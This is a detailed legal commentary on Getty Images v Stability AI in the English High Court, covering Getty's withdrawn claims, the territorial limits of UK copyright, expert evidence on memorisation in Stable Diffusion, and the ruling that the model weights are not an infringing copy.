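The trial began on 9 June 2025, and the last hearing before closing speeches was on 20 June. In a letter that day, Getty said its decision to drop its claims about training, generated images and its database "reflects the impact of oral evidence". The judge quoted the letter six months later in her High Court ruling on the final order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). In its written closing argument, Getty called the move a "pragmatic decision", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Getty gave a separate reason for dropping each claim.

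### No evidence of training in the UK

Before the trial opened, Getty appeared to accept that the "Final Training" of the model had happened abroad, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a report on the opening by the intellectual property blog The IPKat. But Getty could still win if someone had copied its pictures onto a computer in the UK at an earlier stage.

Most of the evidence about those earlier stages was in Stability's files. Stability disclosed its documents in November 2024, but Getty received unredacted versions only in January 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). About two months before trial, Getty tried to add a detailed statement of its case on development and training (28 pages, according to Bird & Bird). Getty presented this as a clarification, but the judge ruled on 1 May 2025 that it was a very late amendment and that allowing all of it would significantly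 prejudice Stability.

She recognised that Getty's original claim had been vague because Stability held the evidence, but in her view Getty should have added the facts as soon as it had the documents. It could not use its early lack of information as a "get out of jail free card" and then argue whatever the trial evidence supported.

Getty therefore depended on cross-examination. Stability's witnesses said that all the work had run on cloud servers outside the UK. They said nobody had needed to download the training pictures onto British computers, which were not powerful enough for the work. Some of Stability's evidence was weak. Nojus Cebatoriunas, an IT specialist in London, accepted that his search for the laptops available to Stability in the UK had been flawed, though this did not prove that any of them held Getty's photographs. The High Court also found that another witness, the research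 scientist Mikhail Konstantinov, was not candid.

In its closing submissions, Getty maintained that the copying had taken place. It complained that no Stability witness could give clear evidence of the process "from start to finish", and that Stability's witnesses had said only that it happened abroad (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

Neither Mostaque nor Tom Mason, Stability's chief technical officer, gave evidence. In closing, Getty suggested that the judge might use their absence to draw inferences against Stability on the points still in dispute. She refused, partly because nobody had established whether the two men were available, and partly because Getty had not said in any detail what they could have told the court. Taylor Wessing thought her May ruling had already made it fairly clear that she would not fill gaps in the training claim with inferences she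 considered speculative.

### The blocked prompts and the database

The outputs claim had also shrunk by the time of the trial. Getty relied on 13 photographs and about 200 pictures that it had generated with Stable Diffusion. Its prompts were captions from its own website, either copied word for word or reworded by its expert with ChatGPT. Stability called these prompts contrived and said real users would not type them.

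Stability then blocked the prompts. Getty told the court that it had achieved what an injunction would have given it, and that any other remedy would be limited. The judge recorded that Getty had "substantially achieved" the relief it could have won. An injunction only prevents future infringement, so in principle Getty could still have claimed damages for past infringement. But Getty had itself generated the pictures it put in evidence, and it had no realistic estimate of how often other people generated similar ones.

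The block may not protect Getty's photographs very well. According to Taylor Wessing, it applied to the current cloud versions of the model, and it was unclear whether it extended beyond the exact prompts in the case. If it did not, a user could reword a prompt and try again. A filter on Stability's servers also does not affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Getty had other reasons to doubt this claim. To win, it had to show that a generated picture reproduced a "substantial part" of one of its photographs. In one of its examples, involving a picture of the football manager Jürgen Klopp, the experts agreed that Getty's material had contributed to the generated image, but also that the image derived from several similar pictures. Some of Getty's photographers conceded that their photographs had little originality, which would have narrowed the photographs' copyright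 protection.

Because Getty withdrew these claims, the court also did not decide who is responsible when a user's prompt produces an infringing picture. Getty had argued that Stability communicated the pictures to the public, or authorised its users to copy the photographs. On authorisation, The IPKat pointed to *CBS v Amstrad*, a 1988 case about twin cassette decks, in which the House of Lords held that the manufacturer had not authorised its customers' copying. Unlike someone copying a cassette, a user of an image generator may never have seen the original photograph and may not know that the result resembles it, but the court did not rule on whether that difference matters.

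Getty described its database claim as "inherently linked" to the two copyright claims, and database right has the same territorial limit as copyright. The claim also had its own problems. Only businesses from certain countries qualify for the right, so Getty relied on its Irish company. Stability argued that the rights ended when this company transferred them to the American claimant. The judge would have had to interpret a contract under Washington state law to settle that. Getty also accepted that it had no database right in material added after Brexit.

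In December 2025 the judge dismissed all three claims because Getty had pursued them as far as closing submissions "at vast expense". She required the order to record that Getty had then abandoned them, so that no one "in the UK or elsewhere" could later suggest that she had ruled on their merits.

### Copying "in the United Kingdom"

Getty had to prove where the copying took place because section 16 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy the work, among other acts, "in the United Kingdom". Under section 17, copying includes storing a work electronically in any medium. A company that downloads a photograph onto a hard disk in London therefore needs the owner's permission, unless an exception applies.

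Whether an act infringes UK copyright depends on where it takes place. Copying a picture abroad does not infringe, even if the photographer lives in Britain and loses British customers, and even if the company that copied it is British. Getty's original claim relied on Stability's UK registration and its developers in the UK, but these facts could help Getty only as evidence of where the copying had taken place. By the same rule, an American company that owns a UK copyright can sue over copying in London.

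It is less clear how the rule applies when someone in the UK controls a computer abroad. Shakespeare Martineau's *Getty Images vs Stability AI*, a law firm's commentary on the trial, treats downloading and storage on UK hardware as the test, and describes using "the cloud" as unlikely to be enough. It also raises the question of whether the answer would change if employees in the UK had done the work. One could argue that an engineer in London who starts a download onto a server in Virginia makes the copy in Virginia, since the file ends up there. Because Getty withdrew the claim, the judge did not have to decide.

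She also made no finding on where Stability trained the model. She wrote that it was "now accepted" that training and development had not taken place in the UK, but this describes Getty's concession. Stability had always said the training took place abroad but had not asked for a declaration to that effect, so she wrote, "I need make no finding on the point".

The judge also did not decide whether a company may train a model in the UK on other people's photographs without permission. The way the parties argued the case suggests that a commercial developer would have difficulty defending this. Stability did not dispute that storing photographs for training counts as copying, and it did not rely on the exception for temporary copies. Taylor Wessing thought neither argument would have been likely to succeed on these facts. The UK's text and data mining exception, which permits copying for computer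 analysis, covers only non-commercial research.

Other countries are more permissive. *Training and deploying AI models around the world*, a 2025 comparison by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists Japan and Singapore as allowing commercial text and data mining. The EU allows it unless the copyright owner has opted out, and American courts decide case by case whether the copying was "fair use". To get the full benefit of a permissive law, a developer has to do all its copying in that country. If one of its engineers downloads the training pictures elsewhere, the law there applies to the download.

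### Downloaded, hosted abroad or trained in the UK

If a company trains an image generator in the United States on a Leeds photographer's work without her permission, she cannot sue in England over the training, because the copying happened in America. If the company then puts the model weights on Hugging Face and a user in Bristol downloads them, her only copyright claim over the model itself would be for secondary infringement. Section 22 of the 1988 Act covers importing an infringing copy, and section 23 covers possessing or distributing one in the course of business. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

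This claim fails under the November 2025 judgment because the judge held that a model that has never contained the photographs is not an infringing copy. In case a higher court disagreed, she also held that downloading the model would count as importing it, because a download puts a copy on a computer in the UK.

The judge thought it made no difference whether the developer or the user imports the article, because the definition of an infringing copy only requires that someone has imported it or proposes to. A company that puts a file online for others to download may therefore be liable for distribution even if a UK user is the importer. The judge held Stability responsible for distributing its models through Hugging Face. She cited section 23(d), although that paragraph covers distribution outside a business and section 23(c) covers distribution in the course of one.

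The judge found that people in the UK would have downloaded v2.x and SD XL many times, perhaps millions of times. She also found it more likely than not that people in the UK had downloaded SD XL Turbo, one of the SD XL releases, under a licensing programme Stability had run since December 2023. If the Court of Appeal decided that a model can be an infringing copy, these findings would make it hard for Stability to argue that its models never reached the UK.

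DreamStudio users in the UK typed a prompt into a website and received a picture, while the model's weights stayed on a server abroad and all the computation took place there. A claim over the model would fail even if the model were an infringing copy, because it never entered the UK. The judge wrote that "there could never be any act of secondary infringement" through remote software services, and she applied the same reasoning to Stability's Developer Platform. Getty had conceded that using DreamStudio involved no import, so she did not hear the opposing argument, which a future claimant might still make.

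The photographer could also sue over the picture that reaches Bristol, as Getty did in its outputs claim, if that picture reproduces a substantial part of her photograph. She would then have to deal with the unanswered questions about authorisation and communication to the public, including whether a company communicates a picture to the public when it sends it to a single user.

Getty had complained about a similar mismatch at the 2023 hearing. According to Reed Smith, it argued that on Stability's reading of the law, bringing the model into the UK on a memory stick could infringe copyright while supplying it over the internet could not. The judge's later findings treated the two alike, but they left a difference between downloading the model and using it through a website, even though both users can type the same prompt and get a similar picture.

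If the company had trained the model on a server in the UK, it would have copied the photographer's picture there, which section 16 covers directly. She would not have to prove that the model was an infringing copy or that the company knew it was infringing, and it would not matter whether users downloaded the model or reached it through a website. The company would need a licence or an exception. This was the claim Getty originally hoped to prove.

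Stable Diffusion v1.6 is hard to classify because the judge made inconsistent statements, described earlier, about whether people could download it. Bird & Bird's account of the case includes v1.6 in the question about downloads.

The evidence in the judgment suggests that v1.6 was a hosted service. When the court chose which versions the parties would test for watermarks, it specified Hugging Face downloads for the earlier models and SD XL, but DreamStudio for v1.6. Getty's experiments with v1.6 used Stability's online developer service. On the judge's reasoning about remote access, Getty's copyright claim over v1.6 should fail even if a higher court decides that a model can be an infringing copy.

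### Proving where a model was trained

Lawyers who followed the trial were not very surprised that Getty dropped its training claim. Alex Shandro, who observed the trial for A&O Shearman, told the Associated Press that people had always expected the UK connection to be hard to prove, "because we know that most of the training happened in the U.S." (quoted in PetaPixel's *Getty Images Drops Main Copyright Claims Against Stability AI*, 2025).

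Commentators differed on how much of the problem was Getty's own doing. Jones Day's *The UK Getty Trial* (2025) noted Getty's complaint about gaps in Stability's disclosure, which may have made the point harder to explore. Stability said it had spent nearly £3 million on disclosure and had done everything required of it. Taylor Wessing thought the documents had opened up lines of enquiry worth following, including further datasets and more people in the UK, but saw no "smoking gun". It thought it quite possible that Stability had never copied Getty's pictures in the UK. That seems fair, since the gaps in Stability's records could simply reflect poor note-keeping about work done in America.

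Reed Smith drew a list of useful evidence from the High Court's 2023 ruling in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*: where the employees and contractors worked, which machines they used, and whether anyone had transferred data into the UK. The ruling shows that such evidence can be hard to interpret. Amazon's cloud customers choose a region for each service, which determines the data centres used. Stability's finance chief, Peter O'Donoghue, used billing records to argue that the company had trained Stable Diffusion only in American regions, but the records did not separate that work from Stability's other projects.

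The same records showed the transfers involving London that Stability could not yet explain in 2023. A Stability witness said that data had moved between Amazon's data centres in London and the United States, without going to anyone's laptop. Getty replied that a copy in a London data centre would still be a copy in the UK. If that is right, a claimant could rely on a copy in UK cloud storage and would not need to find one on an office computer. The claimant would still have to show what the data contained, which a billing record may not do even if it shows that data moved and roughly how much.

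A claimant also needs records from early enough in the project. Mostaque said work on Stable Diffusion began in late May 2022, less than three months before its release. Getty's expert, Professor Farid, said that in his experience software of this kind takes nine months or more to develop before the final stage of training. Engineers may copy pictures during that time to test a design, possibly on different machines from those they use later. Farid thought Stability had probably used local computers as well as the cloud, though he accepted he could not say where or how the work was done.

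Even good evidence of copying in the UK might prove only a small infringement. Copyright protects each photograph separately, so a folder of test images on a London laptop would support a UK claim over those images, but not over millions of others that the company copied only in America.

Gill Dennis of Pinsent Masons asked how smaller creators could succeed if a company of Getty's size could not. She expected the withdrawal to strengthen calls for developers to disclose what they train on. Disclosure would help photographers find out whether a company had used their work, but Stability had already conceded using some of Getty's pictures. To prove the training claim, Getty needed to know which computers had stored the pictures and in which country, and a list of training data need not include either.

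## The trial evidence on what the model stores

After Getty dropped its training claim, its copyright case rested on the model weights that people in the UK had downloaded. The judge said she could not decide whether Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy "without a clear understanding of what Stable Diffusion actually is". The lawyers, mostly Stability's, had offered analogies, but she found them too controversial to be much help and relied on the technical evidence.

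One expert on each side gave this evidence. Getty called Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who works on digital forensics and co-founded two companies whose software detects manipulated images. Stability called Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, who created the U-Net, the type of network that removes the noise in Stable Diffusion. Brox had also worked part-time for Amazon Web Services, which supplied Stability's computers.

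The two experts disagreed about very little. When the judge asked them to list their remaining disagreements, they mostly recorded further agreement. Getty complained that Brox had not seen some evidence that might have affected his opinions. The High Court accepted the complaint but found his answers under cross-examination technically sound.

### What the experts agreed

Brox gave evidence that a diffusion model learns the statistics of the patterns associated with particular words in the captions, and generates new images from those statistics without accessing the training images. Getty did not challenge this, and the judge accepted it.

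A single picture has little effect on the weights when its batch comes up. Unless the training set contains another copy, the picture has no further effect until the software has gone through the whole set and started again. Engineers call one complete pass an epoch.

The experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can generate images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, and others that derive partly or wholly from a training image. According to their technical primer, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images.

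This is slightly at odds with the judge's summary that the experts agreed the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". In their joint statement, the experts made the narrower claim that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". A network could store no pixel values directly and still produce a particular photograph whenever someone types the right caption.

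### The size of the weights file

Brox supported his evidence with a calculation. The pictures listed in LAION-5B take up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights for v1.1 to v1.4 come in a file of 3.44 gigabytes. That is the size one would expect for the main network's 860 million weights at four bytes each. The ratio is

220,000 GB ÷ 3.44 GB ≈ 64,000

The file's size works out to about 0.59 bytes for each of the 5.85 billion pictures, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter of the alphabet. The average picture on the list takes up about 38,000 bytes.

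The comparison exaggerates the gap, because nobody trained Stable Diffusion on the whole list. The portions used for its versions contain about 3 billion entries, which raises the average to 1.1 bytes per image. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts the training set for v1.4, the model tested in the paper, at only 160 million images. That figure gives about 21 bytes per image, but the images together are still about 1,750 times larger than the file. Brox was therefore right that the weights cannot hold all the training images.

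But an average does not show how a network divides up its capacity. If the weights were an ordinary disk, they could hold about 91,000 average pictures and nothing else. A hundred such pictures would take up about 0.1 per cent of the space. The 12.3 million items that Stability admitted were on the English list would need about 460 gigabytes, so the same arithmetic rules out wholesale storage of Getty's pictures. It cannot rule out storage of a particular photograph, whether a network needs more or less room for a picture than an image file does.

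Mostaque had used similar numbers to promote the model. In 2022 he said that 100 terabytes of images had gone into a file of two to four gigabytes, which was "about as compressed as you can get". Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, quote this remark and consider it technically accurate. In information theory, training compresses the data into a representation good enough for making predictions, but that doesn't mean anyone can recover all the images from the file.

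### Why models memorise some pictures

The experts thought the main cause was repetition. A network trained for too long on the same pictures, or on too narrow a range, can "overfit", meaning it makes small errors on its training pictures and large ones on new pictures. Engineers try to avoid this because they want a generator that can respond to new prompts.

A picture can appear repeatedly in training because the training set contains many copies of it or because the software makes many passes over the set. The first stage of training for v1.1 shows the effect of copies. It used only about a fifth of the English list, so a picture listed once had roughly a one in five chance of appearing. A picture listed 500 times would have appeared about 100 times, pushing the weights in much the same direction each time.

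LAION removed duplicates from its list, but this kind of cleaning often misses many of them. According to Nasr and colleagues, people who build image datasets commonly remove entries with the same address and caption without comparing the pictures. A photograph posted on hundreds of websites has a different address on each, so this method misses the copies. Getty licenses the same news photographs to many publications, so some of its pictures could plausibly have been repeated. However, Getty did not argue that training had favoured any particular work.

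The other factor the experts identified was outliers, their term for patterns that the network cannot easily represent together with the rest of its training data. Ordinary beach scenes have much in common, so the same weights can be used for all of them. An unusual poster may have little in common with other images, so if it appears often enough in training, memorising it may be the easiest way to reduce the error.

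Later experiments on small models support the point about repetition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that text diffusion models first learned general patterns and began to copy only after more training. The training needed before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, as it also did in image models. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026), researchers trained a model on sets of pictures 32 pixels square. As they made the sets smaller, a larger share of the images the model generated were memorised. With small enough sets, the model could restore a training picture even when 95% of its values were hidden. These results explain the mechanism, but they do not give a rate of memorisation for Stable Diffusion, which is much larger and works differently.

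### The search for copies in Stable Diffusion

The experts cited a study by Nasr and colleagues for evidence about Stable Diffusion itself. The judgment calls it the Carlini study, after Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher and one of its lead authors. His team tested whether an outsider could recover training pictures from v1.4 by entering prompts.

The researchers started with the pictures most likely to be memorised. Comparing 160 million images with one another pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing, so they used CLIP, the program LAION had used to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into a list of 512 numbers. They counted images with very similar lists as near-duplicates. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in total.

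Next the researchers looked for captions that kept producing the same result. Each attempt starts from different noise, so they treated ten or more near-identical pictures among the 500 as a probable copy of a training image. The software initially rated many unrelated pictures as similar because they had plain grey backgrounds, so the researchers had it divide each image into 16 tiles and compare two images by the tiles that differed most.

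Finally, they compared the suspected copies with the training pictures. They measured the distance between two images as

distance(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the values at the same point in each picture and d is the number of values. The result is 0 for identical pictures and can be no higher than 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. The researchers accepted anything up to 0.15 as a copy and found 94. They then checked the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye and found 13 more near-copies that the formula had missed. The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.

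The best-known example is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. When the researchers typed her name, v1.4 generated a picture at a distance of only 0.031 from a photograph in the training set. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced a picture that was plainly of Obama, but its distance from the nearest training images was above 0.3, so the researchers did not count it as memorised.

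Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. The experts told the court that the study had found memorisation of pictures with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates. About 58% of the copied pictures mainly showed a recognisable person, and 35% carried a notice that restricted copying. The researchers also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the training set and recovered none of them from Stable Diffusion. The same method recovered three of 500 from Imagen, a larger Google model, and all three appeared only once in its training data, so a model can memorise a picture without duplicates.

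Lawyers have used the results both to attack AI companies and to defend them, and Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, objected to some of the arguments on each side. One court filing compared the 109 copies with the 175 million generated images, a rate of about one in 1.6 million. Carlini replied that the 500 attempts for each picture were a single test, so the 109 should be compared with the 350,000 pictures tested, a rate of about one in 3,200. He thought even this rate could be misleading, because the team was looking for leaks of private information and counted only cases it was sure of. The 109 is therefore a minimum, and a search designed around copyright might have found many more.

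The rate does not necessarily hold for the rest of the training set either, because the researchers chose the pictures with the most duplicates. Carlini also pointed out that they had found no copies of Getty's images, although Getty had cited the study in a court filing. They tested v1.4, and Getty could not pursue its copyright claim over downloads of that version because CompVis had released it.

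### Later versions and partial copies

Exact copying seems to be less common in later models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that it is much rarer in models trained on data with duplicates removed. The paper examines 500 known cases of memorisation. For v1.4 it covers both exact copies and "template" copies, which repeat the composition of a training picture but vary some of the details. For v2.0 it covers only template copies, and many of the supposedly memorised examples turned out not to be very similar to the originals. This would have made it harder for Getty to show memorisation in v2.x, one of the two groups of models still in its copyright claim. The paper did not test the other, SD XL.

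Removing duplicates only partly solves the problem. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from a standard set of 50,000 small pictures and trained a new model on the rest. The number of training images they could recover from a million attempts fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect for models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely linked to duplication.

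A model may also memorise only part of a picture. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites research that distinguishes this "local" memorisation from the copying of whole images and finds it harder to detect. Copying a substantial part of a photograph is enough to infringe, but a test that compares whole pictures could miss a copied figure against a new background.

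### Whether the weights contain a memorised picture

In their study, Nasr and colleagues left open whether a network that can produce near-copies "contains" its training data. Carlini has since said that the model must have "somewhere internally stored" the Lotz portrait. His reasoning is persuasive. A woman's name does not specify her pose, her clothes or the background, and the starting noise is random, so if the same photograph keeps appearing, those details must come from the weights.

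Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann take a similar view in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). They count a piece of training data as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They also stress that much of what these models do is generalise from large amounts of data. On their account, a model may contain some works and not others, as the experts' primer more or less implied.

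*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which Lemley and Cooper both worked on, found that memorisation varied between models, between books, and within a single book. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, a model released by Meta, generated almost all of the first Harry Potter book from a short piece of its opening. The same procedure failed with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Image models may memorise less than language models. Carlini suggested that a picture might take more room than a passage of text, though he called this "baseless conjecture".

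Lemley and Cooper also argue that memorisation is a property of the model, whether or not anyone types the prompt that reveals it. A failed search therefore does not prove that a work is absent. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out that nobody can query a model for a list of everything it has memorised, so a photographer may be unable to find her picture in the weights and a developer cannot be certain that it isn't there.

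Other scholars accept that models memorise but deny that memorisation in this form should matter in copyright law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Oren Bracha objects that treating encoded data as a copy focuses on the physical side of copying, while copyright protects expression. Others argue that a purely technical reproduction does not use the work as a work, since it communicates nothing to anybody. These arguments are about what the law should count as a copy, so better measurements of memorisation would not settle them.

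Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and find a copy in a model only where the work is easy to extract. They think this is the most likely result under current law but find it unsatisfying. Lemley discloses that he used to represent defendants in AI copyright cases, including one against Stability, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics a week after the English judgment.

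### What Getty conceded

Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of any of its copyright works and did not store copies of them. It did not argue that the model had memorised its photographs, or that the weights included or amounted to a reproduction of any work. The High Court recorded that there was no evidence that the model had memorised a Getty work through over-exposure to it, or that any image had been derived from one.

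Getty had already withdrawn its outputs claim, so the judge did not have to decide whether any generated picture, such as the one in the Klopp example, reproduced a Getty photograph. On the remaining claim, she recorded what Getty had chosen to argue and the evidence it had put forward, but she did not find that Stable Diffusion had never memorised a Getty photograph.

To argue memorisation, Getty would have had to prove it for each photograph, in a version of the model that Stability had released for download. It might have succeeded for only a handful of heavily duplicated pictures out of millions. Getty instead argued that it did not need to prove memorisation, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. This argument potentially covered every copyright work used in training, but it meant that both sides agreed the weights did not store Getty's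 photographs. On that basis, the judge held that the model was not an infringing copy.

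## November 2025: why the court held that the model is not an infringing copy

Because both sides agreed that the weights store none of Getty's photographs, the rest of the copyright claim depended on the wording of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Getty had to show that the weights were both an "article" and an "infringing copy". The judge held that they were an article but not an infringing copy, so the claim failed. When the High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal, it noted that no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model.

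### The wording of the Act

Under section 17, copying a photograph means reproducing it "in any material form", including "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". A copy counts even if it is transient or incidental to some other use of the work. This definition applies to the words "copying" and "copies" throughout the part of the Act that deals with copyright, and the judge later relied heavily on this.

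Section 22 forbids importing infringing goods into the UK without the copyright owner's licence, except for private and domestic use. Section 23 forbids possessing them in the course of a business, selling them, hiring them out, exhibiting or distributing them commercially, and giving them away on a scale that harms the copyright owner. Under both sections, the goods must be "an article" that is "an infringing copy of the work", and the person dealing in them must know this or have reason to believe it.

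Under section 27(2) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (1988), an article is an infringing copy if "its making constituted an infringement" of copyright, as with a pirated disc burned in Manchester. UK copyright does not cover manufacturing abroad, so section 27(3) adds a hypothetical test for imports. An imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".

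Getty based its claim on that imaginary act of making. It said the article was the set of model weights, which engineers make by repeatedly exposing them to the training pictures, and that this "fundamentally alters" the weights. Both sides agreed that training involves storing copies of the pictures. Getty argued that Stability would have infringed copyright if it had done all of this in London, so the weights became an infringing copy when they arrived in the UK. Section 27(3) does not specify what the article must contain. On this reading, it also would not matter whether the training was lawful in the United States, since the court considers only how UK law would have treated it.

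Stability disputed both parts of the argument, saying that an article must be a physical object and that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. It said the model had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work" and called Getty's reading "exorbitant".

### Whether a file can be an article

The Act does not define "article". Getty argued that the word is very general, since people speak of a news article or an article of the constitution. It also pointed out that the Act uses the word for something that is a "copy", and copies can be electronic. Stability relied on Stroud's Judicial Dictionary, which collects the meanings of words in statutes and cases, and said that none of its examples used "article" to cover abstract information. Stability added that people can import or possess only physical things.

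The judge found dictionary definitions of "article" of little help. She thought the word was "no more than a generic term for an object, item or thing", and that its meaning depends on the context. It usually refers to something physical, but an article of faith is not physical. She therefore started with the meaning of "infringing copy". Sections 22 and 23 apply to articles that are infringing copies, so if an infringing copy can be intangible, an article can be too.

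To decide whether an infringing copy can be intangible, the judge looked to section 17, which refers to storing a work "in any medium". In 1988 that meant media such as floppy disks and magnetic tape, and today it also includes cloud storage. She held that Parliament had plainly intended to cover any means of storing electronic copies. She also cited a 2022 decision of the EU's Court of Justice, made in a slightly different context, that saving a work in a user's cloud storage reproduces it.

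Getty supported this reading with the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means that courts normally interpret it in the light of later changes, including technology that nobody could have foreseen when Parliament passed it. In a 1981 case, Lord Wilberforce explained that new facts may come within an old statute if they belong to the same "genus" as the facts Parliament had in mind, but that judges cannot fill gaps by asking what Parliament would have done. The judge thought that cloud storage and floppy disks were of the same genus, and Stability did not suggest that the Act was limited to the technology of 1988.

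Her remark that cloud copies have "no physical instantiation" is technically wrong, because cloud files are stored on disks in data centres, but her conclusion can still hold. When someone in the UK downloads the weights from Hugging Face, no physical object is sent to them. If only a physical thing could be an article, the obvious candidate would be the user's own hard disk, which Stability neither imported nor distributed.

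The judge rejected all of Stability's further arguments. One was that Parliament already knew about electronic copies in 1988 and could have provided for them expressly. She replied that this "tilts at the wrong windmill", because on Stability's own account intangible storage did not exist in 1988, so Parliament could not have left it out on purpose.

Stability also relied on cases about importing and possessing things. In *LA Gear v Hi-Tec* (1992), a judge had said that goods are imported when they physically arrive in the country, but those goods were shoes and nobody had raised the question of electronic files. Stability cited *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) to argue that nobody can possess intangible information. The judge in *Getty* accepted that the common law distinguishes sharply between tangible and intangible property, but the Court of Appeal in *Your Response* was not interpreting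 the copyright statute.

Getty made a more technical argument from section 56 of the Act that infringing copies can be electronic. Someone who buys a program in electronic form may make a backup, as the terms of purchase allow, and later pass the program on but keep the backup. Unless the terms of sale deal with the matter, section 56(2) then treats the backup as an infringing copy, and section 27(6) brings it within the general definition. At the 2023 hearing Getty had also relied on later amendments to section 27(6), but by closing speeches it accepted that section 56(2) was the only relevant provision that had been in the Act from the start.

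Stability drew the opposite conclusion from section 56, arguing that Parliament needed a special rule because an electronic copy would not otherwise qualify. The judge thought section 56(2) was there to settle the status of a backup after the transfer, which would otherwise be unclear because the backup was lawful when the buyer made it. That seems right, since a lawful backup would fall outside section 27(2) on any medium, including a floppy disk.

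Finally, Stability asked the judge to read Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. English courts use Hansard to interpret an Act only if the wording is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to absurdity. The judge admitted that the meaning of "article" was "not entirely straightforward", but she did not think the wording met that test. In any case, the passages Stability cited seemed mainly about broadcasts and cable programmes, so they would not have settled the point.

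The High Court therefore held that an electronic copy in intangible storage can be an infringing copy, and therefore an "article". Otherwise, these sections would not protect copyright owners when someone makes an electronic copy and deals in it electronically. The patent and trade mark attorneys D Young & Co noted in *UK High Court AI technology infringement challenges* that in 2023, when the court left the question for trial, it had already seen good policy reasons for including intangible articles.

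This part of the ruling affects much more than AI. For example, if a business supplies pirated e-books to UK readers from a server abroad, the files can be infringing copies because they contain the books. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that accepting intangible articles appeared to depart from EU copyright principles and raised important questions about how this fits with the EU law that the UK kept after Brexit.

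Getty won the point, but the judge's reasoning hurt the rest of its case. The judge had tied the meaning of "article" to "infringing copy", and the meaning of "infringing copy" to the definition of copying in section 17. Getty now had to show that the weights were an "infringing copy", even though it accepted that they were not a copy of anything it owned.

### The memory chip in *Sony v Ball*

Both sides relied on *Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball & Ors* (*Sony v Ball*), a 2004 High Court of England and Wales case about games consoles. Sony put hidden codes on its PlayStation 2 discs that ordinary copying equipment did not record. The console checked for these codes and would not play a disc without them, so home-made copies did not work. The same system stopped European consoles from playing American or Japanese games. Gaynor Ball sold a chip called Messiah 2, which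 bypassed this check so that the console would play copied discs and games from other regions.

Sony sued under section 296 of the 1988 Act, which deals with devices that defeat copy protection. In its original form, the section applied only if the seller knew or had reason to believe that people would use the device to make "infringing copies". Ball's barrister argued that they would not. The Messiah 2 let the console load a game from the disc into its working memory, a RAM chip, where the copy lasted a small fraction of a second. It did not copy the disc itself. The barrister accepted that loading the game was copying, but said that a RAM chip holding such a brief copy was not an infringing "article".

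He conceded that a chip storing the game permanently would be an article, and that an erasable chip would be one too, even if someone wiped it within a second or two. But he could not say how briefly a chip had to hold the game before it no longer counted as an article. Mr Justice Laddie rejected the argument, holding that the RAM chip was always an article and was an infringing copy while it contained the game.

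Getty relied on Laddie's remarks that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". It argued that the weights were infringing because of how they were made, whether or not they retained anything. It thought its case was simpler than Sony's, because the PlayStation chip existed before any game was on it, whereas Getty's pictures were copied while the weights were being made.

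Stability relied on a different remark, that the chip was "only an infringing article for a short time", meaning while it contained the game. The judge preferred this reading and could not see how an article could be an infringing copy if it had never contained a copy.

The judge's reading of *Sony v Ball* fits the case better than Getty's does. If the way an article was made were enough to make it an infringing copy, the PlayStation chip would have remained one after the game data had gone, and Laddie held that it did not. But the case does not really settle the question, because the chip did briefly contain a copy, so Laddie had no reason to consider an article that had never contained one.

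In Stability's case, the closest equivalent to the PlayStation chip is the processor memory in Amazon's cluster, which held temporary copies of the pictures during training. If that memory had been in the UK, it would probably have been an infringing copy for as long as it held one of Getty's pictures. But UK users downloaded the model's weights, and nobody imported the processors.

### Whether an infringing copy must have been a copy

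Getty described Stability as arguing that an article infringes only if it continues to contain a copy. The judge said this description was wrong. Stability accepted that an article could infringe if it had contained a copy even momentarily. By closing speeches, the dispute was therefore only about articles that are made using infringing copies but never contain them.

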